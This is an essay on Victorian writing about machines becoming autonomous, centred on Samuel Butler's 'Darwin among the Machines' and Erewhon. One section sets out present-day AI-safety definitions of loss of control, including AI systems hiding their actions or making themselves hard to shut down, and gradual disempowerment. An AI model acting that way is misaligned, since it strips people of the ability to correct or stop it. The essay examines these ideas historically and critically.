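# Nineteenth-century arguments about intelligent machines and human loss of control

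## What nineteenth-century writers knew about machines and evolution

Between the 1840s and 1900, a small number of writers, most of them British, argued that machines might one day think, reproduce, escape human direction or replace humanity. Others argued that machines could do none of these things. The best known of these writers is the English author Samuel Butler, who in 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a newspaper a letter predicting that machines would come to rule people. Nobody then had a working general-purpose computer, but these writers did have the steam-powered factory and, from 1859, Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces the idea of evolving machines to the combination of factory and theory. People were already talking about machines that make machines when Darwin explained how things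 that reproduce can change.

### What machines could do by 1860

The Victorians called a machine "self-acting" if it regulated itself without an operator's constant attention. The steam-engine governor is the simplest example. A steam engine speeds up when its load falls, for instance when workers disconnect some of the looms it drives, and slows down when the load rises. An attendant could correct for this by opening or closing the throttle valve that lets steam into the cylinder, but none was quick and careful enough to keep the speed steady.

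In 1788 James Watt adapted a device from mill-work to regulate the speed of steam engines. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from an upright spindle, which the engine turns. When the engine runs too fast, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the throttle, so less steam enters and the engine slows. When it runs too slowly, the balls sink and the linkage opens the throttle. Neglecting the weight of the arms and linkage, the balls settle at a depth h = g/ω² below their pivot, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second. This depth is about 25 centimetres at 60 turns a minute and about 20.5 at 66, so a 10 per cent increase in speed lifts the balls by more than 4 centimetres, which is enough to move a valve.

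In *On Governors* (1868), the physicist James Clerk Maxwell defined a governor as a part that keeps a machine's speed "nearly uniform". Engineers now call this kind of self-correction feedback, and the Clerk Maxwell Foundation likens governors to the cruise control in a car. Maxwell also worked out when a governor's corrections die away and when they grow into a damaging oscillation. By one estimate Britain had some 75,000 governors at about that date, so readers in the 1860s already had real examples of machines that corrected themselves. But a governor corrected only one quantity, in one way, and a person had chosen the speed.

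The self-acting mule automated a task that had required skill. A mule spins cotton by drawing the fibres out on a moving carriage while spindles twist them, and it winds the thread on to the spindles as the carriage runs back. Winding was the hard part, because the spindle speed has to vary as the thread builds up, and on the older mule an experienced man judged it by hand. The Manchester engineer Richard Roberts patented mechanisms in 1825 and 1830 that varied the speed automatically. Andrew Ure (1835), in *The Philosophy of Manufactures*, reported that mill owners who adopted the self-acting mule discharged most of their male spinners and kept the adolescents and children. One owner near Stockport expected to save £50 a week by dismissing nearly forty men. Ure, who was enthusiastic about factories, thought every improvement in machinery tended "to supersede human labour altogether, or to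 diminish its cost". Later writers used the same verb, "supersede", about humanity as a whole.

Machine tools cut metal parts for other machines. Samuel Smiles's *Industrial Biography* (1863) describes the workshop of Joseph Clement, a London toolmaker who had a machine planing the bars of lathes and the sides of looms before 1820. His larger planing machine, at work from 1825, took pieces six feet square and often ran day and night. Clement charged 18 shillings a square foot, but once other workshops had planing machines, the price fell to a penny-halfpenny, one 144th of his price. His lathe of 1827 regulated its own speed. A cutter moving from the rim of a spinning plate towards the centre meets less metal with each turn, so the lathe adjusted its speed to pass equal amounts of metal under the cutter in equal times.

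In 1861, the engineer William Fairbairn told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that when he first came to Manchester, workmen made all the machinery there by hand. Self-acting tools had since taken over the work, and Fairbairn credited them with "an almost creative power" (quoted by Electric Scotland). The phrase was an exaggeration, because people still designed each part, set up the tools and assembled the finished machines.

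The mathematician Charles Babbage tried to mechanize arithmetic as the mule had mechanized spinning. Printed mathematical tables were full of mistakes (Smiles mentions forty on a single page), and Babbage designed his Difference Engine to compute the tables using only addition. For example, the gaps between the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 are 1, 3, 5, 7, and the gaps between those gaps are always 2. Adding 2 to 7 gives the next gap, 9, and adding 9 to 16 gives the next square, 25. Toothed wheels can do these additions, and with enough columns of differences the same procedure works for any polynomial, a formula built from powers of a number.

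Babbage hired Clement to make the engine. In 1832 Clement assembled a working section, roughly a seventh of the whole, before the two men quarrelled. The government had spent about £17,000 when it gave up on the project in 1842. By then Babbage had moved on to the Analytical Engine, a far more general design with a store for numbers, a "mill" to operate on them, and punched cards to carry the instructions. It could follow different instructions depending on an earlier result, which is a large part of what makes a modern computer general-purpose. Babbage never built more than trial pieces of it. Two Swedes, Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard, did finish a working difference engine in 1853, and the British government later bought a copy. By 1860, then, machines could calculate automatically, but the Analytical Engine, the subject of Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on what an engine can and cannot originate,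 had not been built.

### Natural selection in three steps

Darwin and the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace arrived separately at natural selection, and a meeting of the Linnean Society in London heard papers by both in July 1858. The process has three steps:

1. **Variation.** Members of a species differ slightly from one another.
2. **Inheritance.** Offspring tend to resemble their parents, including in these differences.
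3. **Differential survival.** More young appear than can live, and those whose differences help them survive and breed leave more offspring.

When this repeats over enough generations, the helpful differences become common and add up, with no need for foresight or a designer. Wallace (1858), in *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, illustrated the pressure behind the third step by calculating that, on modest assumptions about breeding, one pair of birds would become nearly ten million in fifteen years. (He later corrected this to more than two thousand million.) Bird numbers do not grow like that, so almost all of those birds must die early. Wallace argued that giraffes have long necks because longer-necked animals could reach food that the others could not and outlived them in the first scarcity, not because giraffes stretched for leaves.

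Wallace, one of the two discoverers of natural selection, used the steam engine to explain how selection keeps animals in balance. He wrote that its action is "exactly like that of the centrifugal governor", because it removes badly proportioned animals before the fault can become large. This was five years before Butler's letter compared machines to living things. Wallace's comparison is only partial, because a governor automatically returns an engine to a speed that somebody has chosen, while selection has no such setting. Wallace saw no reason to assign "definite limits" to how far selection could move a species from its original type.

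### Machines that make machines

The idea of a machine that reproduces is older than Darwin's theory. In *Natural Theology* (1802), the clergyman William Paley argued that living things must have a designer, just as a watch found lying on a heath must have had a maker. He then supposed that the watch contained a mould, or a set of lathes and files, for making another watch like itself. Paley thought the finder should admire the maker even more, and that the design would still need explaining, because the first watch had produced the second without designing it. Paley's watches copy themselves exactly, so they would be the same after a thousand generations. Darwin's theory later showed what small inherited differences could do.

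Factories made the idea of living machines less fanciful. Dorothy Wordsworth, watching a steam pump at a Scottish mine in 1803, had already written that it seemed to have taken a first step "from brute matter to life and purpose". In *Mechanical Transformations*, Halamek (2021) finds that both friends and critics of industry described machines as living things throughout the period. Ure even said that steam-engines furnish the means "not only of their support but of their multiplication". He was describing an economic process in which engines drained the pits and raised the coal, and the demand for coal gave work to more miners and engineers.

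Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, went further in his novel *Coningsby* (1844). His narrator, describing industrial Manchester, asks why anyone should deny that a machine lives, since it breathes, moves and has a voice. He adds that the greatest mystery is "to view machines making machines". This was a fair description of the workshops, although people worked at every stage and Clement's planing machine made bars for lathes and sides for looms, not other planing machines. "Machine reproduction" can therefore mean either a single machine copying itself, as in Paley, or a group of machines together making the parts for more machines, with or without human help. In 1844 only the group version existed, and it needed a great deal of human help.

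The American botanist Asa Gray compared evolution to the development of boats in his review of Darwin's *Origin* for *The Atlantic* in July 1860. Fitting a new rig or rudder to an old boat, he said, corresponds to variation. "If boats could engender", the improvements would pass to their offspring as they do in cattle. Owners would pick the best sorts for each purpose, the rest would fall out of use, and in time one original boat would give rise to the skiff, the sloop and other kinds. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of these ideas, calls the passage perhaps the first published analogy between biological evolution and the development of technology.

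Gray wanted to explain Darwin and was probably not forecasting anything about boats. His illustration does not quite describe natural selection, because the owners improve the boats and choose among them, which is closer to cattle breeding. It also assumes that boats could reproduce. Machines of 1860 varied, and some designs outlasted others, but they did not reproduce, so anyone who wanted to apply Darwin to machines seriously had to find a substitute for inheritance.

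### Huxley and the idle mind

T. H. Huxley, the biologist who had become Darwin's chief public defender, made it harder to assume that a lack of feeling and knowledge would limit what machines could do if they evolved. In 1874 he gave a lecture in Belfast called "On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History". The French philosopher René Descartes had held that animals are machines without feeling. Huxley thought that animals probably do feel, but that their feelings have no effect on what they do.

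Huxley drew part of his evidence about consciousness and behaviour from frogs. A frog that has lost the front part of its brain sits still until something disturbs it, yet it swims if thrown into water and climbs to keep its balance if the hand beneath it tilts. Huxley also described a French sergeant with a head wound who periodically walked, dressed and smoked while apparently aware of nothing. If complicated, useful behaviour can go on without consciousness, Huxley reasoned, then perhaps consciousness never causes behaviour. He compared consciousness to the steam-whistle of a locomotive, which accompanies the engine's work but has no influence on its machinery. He extended this theory, called automatism, to people, whom he described as conscious automata.

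Huxley's evidence falls well short of showing that consciousness has no effects. Nobody could check what the frog or the sergeant felt, and even if they felt nothing, consciousness could still affect what a healthy animal does. The American psychologist William James objected in 1879 that if consciousness had no effects, natural selection could not have favoured it, and its steady growth in the animal kingdom would be hard to explain. Huxley's claim mattered to the argument about machines even if it was wrong, because a leading scientist had said publicly that intelligent behaviour might not require awareness. George Eliot's essay on unconscious machines appeared five years after he said it.

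### What "loss of control" means

The phrase "loss of control" comes from present-day AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The 2026 edition, as Gruetzemacher (2026) quotes it in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, requires that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers uses a less strict definition. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it refers to people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model" and doesn't mention permanence. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared many such definitions in *Degrees,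 Dynamics, and Preparedness* and found no agreed one. The definitions broadly share the idea that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the machines that shape their future.

Humans can lose control of machines in two ways. In the active form, machines act against human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. The common word for this is "takeover", whether it happens suddenly or slowly. In the passive form, people hand over decisions because the machines are fast or trustworthy or because a competitor has already done so, and after a while nobody can follow the decisions well enough to step in. "Gradual disempowerment" is the current name for a slow loss of this kind, without a revolt or a decisive moment.

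*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts both forms as loss of control, but much research deals only with the active one. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) focus on the active form in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* because they consider a system that resists correction harder to recover from than one that is only unpredictable. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without any machine gaining it.

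People can hand a task to a machine without losing control of the machine. When a steam engine had a governor, the attendant no longer worked the throttle, but the owner could still change the speed or put out the fire under the boiler. The Victorian disputes were largely about whether people would keep this control as machines improved and they came to depend on them.

### The main texts, 1843 to 1899

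Some of these texts had few or no readers when they were written. Henry Adams gave his warning in a private letter. Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, read "Ye Machine" to a Cambridge discussion club, and it was not published until 1994.

| Year | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | Ada Lovelace, notes on the Analytical Engine | Whether a machine can originate anything |
| 1844 | Benjamin Disraeli, *Coningsby* | Machines making machines |
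| 1847 | R. Thornton, "The Age of Machinery" | Calculating machines that might mend their own defects |
| 1855 | Herman Melville, "The Bell-Tower" | A mechanical figure that kills its maker |
| 1860 | Asa Gray, review of the *Origin* | Boats that "could engender" |
| 1862 | Henry Adams, letter to his brother | Engines beyond human strength to control |
| 1863 | Samuel Butler, "Darwin among the Machines" | Machines as humanity's successors |
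| 1865 | Samuel Butler, "Lucubratio Ebria" | Machines as extensions of the body |
| 1867 | Karl Marx, *Capital*, volume 1 | Workers as attachments to the factory |
| c. 1867 | Alfred Marshall, "Ye Machine" | A design for a machine that learns |
| 1872 | Samuel Butler, *Erewhon* | A people that destroyed its machines |
| 1874 | T. H. Huxley, lecture on animal automatism | Consciousness without effects |
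| 1879 | George Eliot, "Shadows of the Coming Race" | Unconscious machines replacing people |
| 1889 | W. Grove, *The Wreck of a World* | A revolt of self-reproducing machines |
| 1893 | Jerome K. Jerome, "The Dancing Partner" | A clockwork dancer that nobody can stop |
| 1899 | Ambrose Bierce, "Moxon's Master" | A chess-playing machine that kills its inventor |

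## Samuel Butler's argument that machines will rule us

Samuel Butler was 27 when he wrote "Darwin among the Machines". He had left Cambridge in 1858 with a first-class degree in classics, and his family expected him to become a clergyman like his father. Instead, he refused ordination and persuaded his father to pay for his emigration to New Zealand (Robinson 1990, *Butler, Samuel*). By late 1860 he had set up a sheep run called Mesopotamia, which *Babbage Meets Darwin* places about 90 miles south-west of Christchurch.

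The *Origin* fascinated Butler when he read it in New Zealand, although he later admitted to Darwin that he knew nothing about natural history. In December 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in which one speaker explains natural selection to a friend who dislikes it. The speaker uses the example of cats that settlers had brought to the sheep runs. Once the cats have eaten most of the quail, famine kills the weaker and slower cats, and the survivors improve the breed, just as culling improves a flock of sheep. Darwin came across the dialogue, not knowing who had written it, and tried to get a magazine editor to reprint it. *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of Butler's New Zealand journalism, includes both the dialogue and Darwin's note to the editor.

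*The Press* published Butler's letter to the editor, "Darwin among the Machines", on 13 June 1863. Butler signed it "Cellarius", which Primrose (1960), in *Butler and Mesopotamia*, explains as a Latin form of his surname. Darwin's own papers include a printed copy. Butler recalled in his 1901 preface to *Erewhon* that he enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel, which came out in 1872. His argument changed between the letter and the novel, which is easy to miss when quotations from the two are combined. In the letter, Butler predicts that machines will be morally better than people, and he wants to destroy all of them. The novel's anti-machine writer, who would never trust a machine's moral sense, wants to destroy only the more recent machines.

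### Four steps to machine supremacy

Butler, in *Darwin among the Machines*, traces all machinery back to the lever, much as Darwin traced species back to common ancestors. He then asks the reader to look at the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship launched in 1858. A "mechanical kingdom", he thinks, has sprung up beside the animal and vegetable ones, and humanity's successor will come from it. The argument has four steps:

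1. Machines improve much faster than animals and plants do.
2. People keep giving machines more self-regulating power, which will be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race".
3. People feed, repair and breed the machines, and more people take up this work every day.
4. Machines will therefore come to rule the world and everyone in it, and only the date is uncertain.

The first step of Butler's argument describes the 1860s fairly. The price of planing metal had collapsed since the 1820s, and no animal had changed comparably in that time. But machines can change quickly without gaining power over people. Butler himself gives the example of the watch, which had developed from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day replace clocks entirely. Watches had become smaller and more delicate, but this had not brought them any closer to ruling people.

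The second step of Butler's argument extrapolates from self-regulating devices. A governor replaces an attendant's judgement about one valve, and Butler expects people to keep adding such devices until together they do the work of a mind. He claims only that self-regulation will serve machines as intellect serves people, not that machines will think as people do. This was a guess in 1863. The self-regulating devices of the day all worked towards targets that a person had set, and Butler gives no reason to expect that combining them would produce a machine that sets its own.

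Butler's third step addresses the problem that machines have no offspring, which had made Asa Gray's breeding boats purely hypothetical. People copy the machines they like and improve the copies, so designs pass from one generation to the next. Butler remarks that "subservience to the use of man" has done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. This is awkward for his argument, because selecting machines for how well they serve people seems unlikely to produce machines that rule them. He did not address this difficulty until *Erewhon*.

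In the fourth step, Butler confuses tending a thing with obeying it. He points to the growing number of men "bound down as slaves to tend" machines. A stoker spends his days meeting a boiler's needs, but he takes his orders from an employer, who can let the fire go out. Butler himself tended sheep at Mesopotamia, his station in New Zealand, without being ruled by them.

### People as well-kept animals

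Butler's picture of life under the machines is cheerful. The machines will have no jealousy, greed or guilty conscience, and people will look up to them as models of self-control. People will feed them, repair them when they break down and build new machines from their remains. Humanity will be to the machines "what the horse and the dog are to man", and will probably be better off than in its present wild state.

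Butler expects the machines to treat people kindly because each side will need the other. Farmers look after their animals because they live off them, and machines will likewise depend on people for fuel, repairs and reproduction. He adds, deadpan, that meat-eating has on balance made animals much happier. If every other animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped at the same moment, he argues, the loss of human life would be terrible, and the machines would be at least as badly off if humanity disappeared.

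The joke about meat shows where the argument is weak. A farmer who needs sheep feeds and shelters them, but he also culls them, sells their lambs and decides which may breed. His need ensures that some sheep stay alive and healthy, but not that he treats them kindly. They also lose this protection if he stops needing them. When motor vehicles took over the work of horses, owners stopped keeping most of the horses.

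Butler is inconsistent about whether machines could ever stop needing people. He first says that the birth of new machines will "remain always in our hands". A few sentences later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, because people would like them to. If machines could also feed and repair themselves, his reason for expecting them to treat people well would disappear.

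### Destroy every machine, or admit defeat

After this pleasant picture, Butler ends the letter by demanding "war to the death" against the machines. He wants people to destroy every one of them at once and return to the primeval condition of the race. If somebody objects that this is impossible, Butler takes that as proof that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest", because it would mean that people have raised a race of beings they cannot destroy and have accepted their bondage.

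Butler's dilemma is hard to escape because he counts a refusal to give up machines as evidence that they rule us. But the English could not have given up wheat in 1863 either, and that did not mean wheat ruled them. People who cannot do without something may still decide how much of it to have, what kind, and who controls it.

Butler treats a country that could shut down its steam engines, but keeps them because they are worth having, the same as one that wants to shut them down and cannot. The first country is still in control of its engines, while the second has lost a good part of that control. Butler also leaves out the middle course his Erewhonians take, which is to destroy some machines and halt the improvement of the rest.

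### The professor's case about minds

In Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*, a traveller finds a country where illness is a crime and the more complicated machines survive only in museums. The inhabitants explain that a learned professor once wrote a book proving that machines would supplant the human race, and that he "carried the country with him". The traveller's translated extracts from the book fill most of chapters 23 to 25. The professor reasons more carefully than Cellarius, though his opinions are not necessarily Butler's. He fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which" machines "are becoming something very different", rather than any existing machine.

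Butler begins by answering the obvious objection that machines are not conscious. In the opening pages of the treatise, which Standard Ebooks prints as *The Book of the Machines*, he imagines an observer who knows no science looking at the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust. The observer would have thought it impossible for anything conscious to develop there, and would have been wrong. Butler concludes that the fact that machines have little consciousness now is "no security" against their having more later.

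The professor then gives his critics two options. If some behaviour that looks purely mechanical already involves a little consciousness, the higher machines may have a little too. If it involves none, human beings descend from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way.

This refutes the claim that an unconscious thing could never give rise to a conscious one. It does not make conscious machines likely, since most of the cooling earth turned into rock and has stayed rock. The professor bases the rest of his argument on timescales. If conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, and machines have advanced so far in the last thousand, then almost anything could happen in another twenty million, and he thinks it safer to stop the process early. How persuasive this is depends on what people would lose by stopping,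 which he takes more seriously than Cellarius did.

He also doubts whether a machine would need a mind like a human one. An insect-eating plant closes on a fly and ignores a raindrop or a stick. A potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall to the window, as if "he knows perfectly well what he wants". The professor asks what consciousness is, if not this. When critics answer that the potato is only reacting to light and heat, he asks whether human feelings are any less mechanical.

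Butler conflates the claim that potatoes are conscious with the claim that a thing can pursue an end effectively without a brain. He offers little support for the first beyond the difficulty of drawing a line between conscious and unconscious things. The potato does illustrate the second, which matters more for machines because a machine that reliably pursued some end could be hard to deal with whether or not it felt anything.

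Potatoes got their goals through natural selection, since those whose shoots missed the light left fewer descendants. A steam engine, by contrast, has a governor because a mill owner wanted his looms to run steadily, so if the engine has any goal, it is the owner's. Butler's professor still has to identify a process that would give machines goals at odds with human ones.

Another critic objects that a steam engine has no will of its own. In chapter 25 of the Standard Ebooks text, *The Machines*, the professor answers that people have none either. An engine driver can stop his train whenever he wants, but he wants to stop only where his employers have told him to, or when something blocks the line. He works because they give him food and warmth, and without them he would stop, as the engine stops without coal. This meets the objection but adds very little to his case. If everything has causes,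 engine drivers, engines and falling leaves are alike in that respect, and that doesn't show which of them will end up in charge.

The professor's argument is stronger when he discusses what machines still lacked. When one locomotive whistled and another got out of its way, the second driver had to hear the signal. The professor expects that machines will one day hear each other directly. He admits that a machine "shows badly in a dilemma", but an oyster too can deal only with the emergencies it is likely to meet, and engineers were constantly equipping steam engines to deal with more emergencies. A person had to do what the machine could not, and much of what engineers called improvement consisted of making that person unnecessary.

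### Reproduction by way of people

The professor sees no reason why people should not be part of the machines' reproductive system, as bees are part of red clover's. He is answering some acquaintances who think machines can never come alive because they cannot breed. He grants, in chapter 24, that nobody will ever see two steam engines with "the young ones playing about the door of the shed". But red clover also needs help to breed, since the bumblebee must fertilise it, and nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

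His critics also point out that machines do not make machines of their own kind. No thimble has ever made another, for example, although machinery can make one. The professor replies that a complicated machine is really "a city or society", and that each of its parts has its own breeders. One machine tool may bore an engine's cylinder while another turns its shaft, and a further department assembles the parts. Most ants and bees never breed either, and their species continue because a few members do. The workshops of 1872 did reproduce machinery in this collective way, with human help.

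The comparison with bees fails in two ways. People can consider whether more machines would be a good thing and agree to stop making them, but a bee visits clover for food without knowing that it is fertilising anything. Also, a clover plant's design is contained in its seed, while a steam engine's design is kept in drawings, books and engineers' heads, so people could stop steam engines from being reproduced by destroying the books and workshops. The Erewhonians later tried to do this.

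Most people who help machines multiply are after something else, as bees are after nectar when they pollinate flowers. An engineer builds engines to earn a living, and the multiplication of engines is a by-product.

### Why giving machines up gets harder

Cellarius wanted to destroy every machine, but the professor accepts that people cannot. He imagines all machines vanishing at once, down to the last knife and rag of clothing, along with all knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food. He says the human race would be extinct in six weeks, apart from a few survivors who would soon be "worse than monkeys".

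This thought experiment is rigged, because the professor counts a shirt as a machine and wipes everybody's memory. He shows only that human beings depend on tools, as they always have. The experiment has no special bearing on steam engines, the machines he wants his readers to worry about.

His argument about steam is much better. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, so withdrawing it would not return people to their former lives. There would be too many of them, as if the population had suddenly doubled with no more food. Suppose, for illustration, that a country can feed ten million people without steam and twenty million with it. Refusing steam at the start would starve no one, but once the population has reached twenty million, giving it up would leave ten million people with nothing to eat. The harm done by turning back grows with the population, which is why the professor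 wants to rebel against the machines' "infant power" at once, even if doing so causes "infinite suffering".

The machines of 1872 depended on people just as heavily. The professor lists the colliers, coal merchants, train drivers and ships that kept engines supplied, and suspects that more men were tending machinery than were tending other men. He is most alarmed that some machines now have "stomachs of their own". A spade gets its power from the digger's food and a plough from the horse's, but a steam engine burns its own fuel. This was a real change, because the strength of people and animals no longer limited what machines could do. But engines still needed people to bring them coal, and only people could decide to end the arrangement.

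### Who does the selecting?

The main objection to Butler is that people decide which machines to build, buy and scrap. They choose the ones that serve them, so the process should produce better servants however long it runs. The professor acknowledges this objection himself, saying that his critics call a machine that stops being useful "doomed to extinction" and the steam engine only "a more economical kind of horse". Butler had practically conceded the point in 1863 with his remark about subservience to the use of man. He also knew from his own trade, sheep farming, that thousands of years of selection by owners had made sheep woollier, meatier and more docile.

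The professor answers that machines "serve that they may rule". He thinks people care more about their material than their spiritual interests, and that machines have "preyed upon" this preference. He argues that animals improve because they struggle with one another, and that machines, which cannot struggle, have got people to do it for them. Anyone who neglects machines, or uses inferior ones, falls behind his competitors and will be "uncomfortable in a variety of ways, and perhaps die".

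Butler's argument makes more sense as an account of what happens when many people choose machines separately than as a literal claim that steam engines are plotting. Taylor and Dorin interpret the treatise in roughly this way, as a theory that people and machines evolve together and that the market drives the process. A mill owner in the 1830s who disliked the self-acting mule could refuse to buy one, but he could not stop other Lancashire mills from using it, and he would go on paying skilled spinners while his rivals cut their costs. The mules that spread were useful to the owners who bought them, and no buyer had to consider whether they were good for the county.

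Butler gives no figures, but an invented example illustrates his logic. Ten mill owners can each buy an engine that earns its owner £100 a year. Each engine also makes the town a little more dependent on engines, which costs each of the ten owners £15.

| What an owner does | Gain from own engine | Loss from all engines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Buys alone | £100 | £15 | £85 better off |
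| Buys, and so do the other nine | £100 | £150 | £50 worse off |
| Holds out while the other nine buy | £0 | £135 | £135 worse off |

Each owner does better by buying, whatever the others do, so all ten buy and end up worse off than when they started. People make every one of these choices for a sensible reason, but none of them wants the combined result.

The professor is therefore right that human selection does not guarantee a result that people would choose. But his conclusion that machines will rule also requires the most profitable machines to be the ones that weaken human control. As some evidence for this, he notes that engineers were keeping improvements that let a steam engine deal with trouble by itself, such as the governor and the self-oiling mechanism. Buyers prefer engines that need less attention because they save on wages, so in selecting for usefulness they also select for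 independence from attendants.

But an engine that needs less attention is not necessarily harder to stop, and buyers want engines they can stop. An engine that kept running after its owner had shut off the steam could wreck his mill, and he would not order another. The market favours human control when buyers can see a danger and would suffer from it themselves, but does so much less reliably when the danger is slow or hard to see, or falls mostly on other people.

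Butler's answer refutes the view that people are safe simply because they choose the machines. He makes a good case that people could be gradually disempowered, drifting into a dependence they would never have agreed to. His case that machines could take over is much weaker, because he gives no reason to expect buyers' choices to produce machines with purposes of their own.

Competition explains why somebody who sees the danger can do little about it alone, but it doesn't explain why most people would not want to do anything. The preference for material gain does, since their food and clothing get cheaper and whatever they lose in exchange has no price.

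### Bondage by imperceptible steps

The professor is aware that many of his countrymen would knowingly accept such a future, and he sets out their reasoning at length. They think people will be comfortable under the machines, for much the same reasons that Cellarius gave in 1863. They say that custom is powerful and that the change will be too gradual to cause anyone's pride a sudden shock. They also believe that people and machines will never fight, and that the revolution is probably more than ten thousand years away in any case.

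These contented people predict that "our bondage will steal upon us noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". In the treatise, the sentence is part of the case for not worrying, though it reads like a warning out of context. The professor accepts the forecast, having already said that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", but he disputes that people should put up with it.

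Slow change hinders resistance less than either side assumes, because it gives people time to compare the present with the past and to reverse course. They are trapped only if something else stops them from acting. The professor has already identified two things that might do so, competition and the growing difficulty of going back.

His argument for why anyone should object to a comfortable servitude is much weaker. He simply recoils from the idea that another kind of being could surpass his race, and says he would "lose all self-respect" if he believed that even one of his remotest ancestors was not human. Yet part of his case about consciousness assumes that human beings evolved from unconscious things. Readers who had accepted Darwin already believed they had non-human ancestors, and might reasonably have asked why non-human successors would be unbearable.

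The professor could have given a stronger reply to the people who expect machines to look after them well. Domestic animals have no say in what happens to them, and they lose everything if their owner's needs change. He comes close to this point when he warns against relying on "the moral sense of any machine", but he never uses that warning to answer them.

### The Erewhonian ban

The professor asks his country to halt all mechanical progress and destroy every improvement of the previous 300 years. He would prefer 500 years but accepts the need for compromise. His opponents want less, and after several years of wrangling everybody settles on 271 years. They disagree mainly over a kind of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, which is popular with washerwomen. The Erewhonians finally rule it dangerous, and the limit is just long enough to include it. They also forbid all new inventions.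 The law treats inventors as if they had typhus fever, which is one of the worst crimes in Erewhon.

In *Death by Mangle*, Gillott (2011) reads the mangle's destruction as a comment on the harsh Poor Law of 1834, since a poor woman in Victorian England could stay out of the workhouse by taking in laundry if she owned a mangle. Gillott also sees it as a sign that Butler had some sympathy with eugenics, because the ban takes a living away from people with weak bodies or minds. His evidence comes mostly from other novels and periodicals of the period; Butler himself only calls the mangle "dangerous". The quarrel over the cut-off date also works as a joke about drawing lines. Age is a poor measure of danger, so any date will condemn some harmless machines and spare some harmful ones, but two hostile parties can agree on a date more easily than on the merits of every device.

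A national ban deals with competition better than individual owners giving up their machines, because no owner falls behind a neighbour who has to obey the same law. It suits a country as isolated as Erewhon, since a nearby state that kept its machines would have had the same advantage over Erewhon that a mill owner with a new engine has over one without.

In chapter 22, also on Project Gutenberg, the traveller learns that a reaction against the ban very nearly succeeded. Machinists and anti-machinists fought a civil war for many years, and the population is said to have fallen by half. The anti-machinists won and wiped out every trace of opposition. During the war, the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion insisted that the anti-machinists use every known improvement in weapons, and several new weapons were invented. Butler is making fun of people who abandon their principles when it suits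 them, but the episode also fits his professor's theory, because the side that gives up its machines first in a war will probably lose.

The victors wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and the treatises on mechanics, but they missed some. About three hundred years later, when no sane person would have considered bringing machinery back, antiquaries began to collect the surviving fragments and write new treatises on what each had done. By the time of the traveller's visit, some five hundred years after the revolution, they had recovered much of the lost knowledge, but the Erewhonians still had no wish to use it. The traveller arrives carrying a watch, the machine Butler had used in 1863 to illustrate mechanical progress. His hosts assure him that the law can be lenient because nobody breaks it any more, and that the watch will be a welcome addition to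 the museum.

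## The argument that machines are extensions of the human body

Two years after his letter on machine supremacy, Butler published a reply to it, *Lucubratio Ebria*, in *The Press* in Christchurch on 29 July 1865. The reply calls it a mistake to treat machines as animals and "to anticipate their final triumph over mankind". Butler attributes the mistake to "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. He now thinks that machines are limbs. On this view, a spade lengthens the arm of the man who uses it, and he has no more reason to fear the spade than to fear his own arm.

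The title means something like "a drunken late-night meditation", and the article opens with its narrator relaxing over hot whisky and water. But Butler says in a letter to a friend that he wrote it "upon tea, not upon whiskey" and deliberated over nearly every sentence. The letter is almost certainly about this article, since he quotes a line from it.

### The mammal that adds to itself

Butler begins by saying that chance and death shaped other animals' limbs over millions of years, and that the animals had no control over the process. Human ancestors found another way when one "wise monkey" learned to carry a stick and a useful one copied him. Carrying sticks gradually made the species upright, and its members found that they could also use the sticks to beat their younger brothers and as levers. Butler now treats the lever as something an ape found he could do with his arm, whereas his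 1863 letter had treated it as the ancestor of a rival kingdom of machines.

Butler argues that the mind grew along with the reach of the body, because people understand what they can handle. He suspects that elephants owe their intelligence to their trunks. Bees have a high civilisation but are "poorly off for hands", and they have never thought of adding to the limbs they were born with. To human eyes, they therefore stay the same from century to century. People cannot stay the same, because every century changes what their bodies can do.

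People also pass their new limbs on. "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship", Butler writes, meaning that a child born in England inherits ploughs and printing presses from society as surely as it inherits hands from its parents. Asa Gray's breeding boats had been hypothetical because real boats do not reproduce. In Butler's view, machines are part of people and do not have to reproduce, since people hand them down, with improvements, to other people.

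Some of Butler's evidence is poor. Fossils now show that human ancestors walked upright well before the oldest known stone tools, although earlier wooden sticks can't be ruled out because they would have rotted. He also claims that Chinese civilisation became as fixed as that of ants when the Chinese stopped inventing new limbs, and he describes peoples with few tools as scarcely human. These were common prejudices, and his claim about China conflicts with his praise of printing, which the Chinese had invented.

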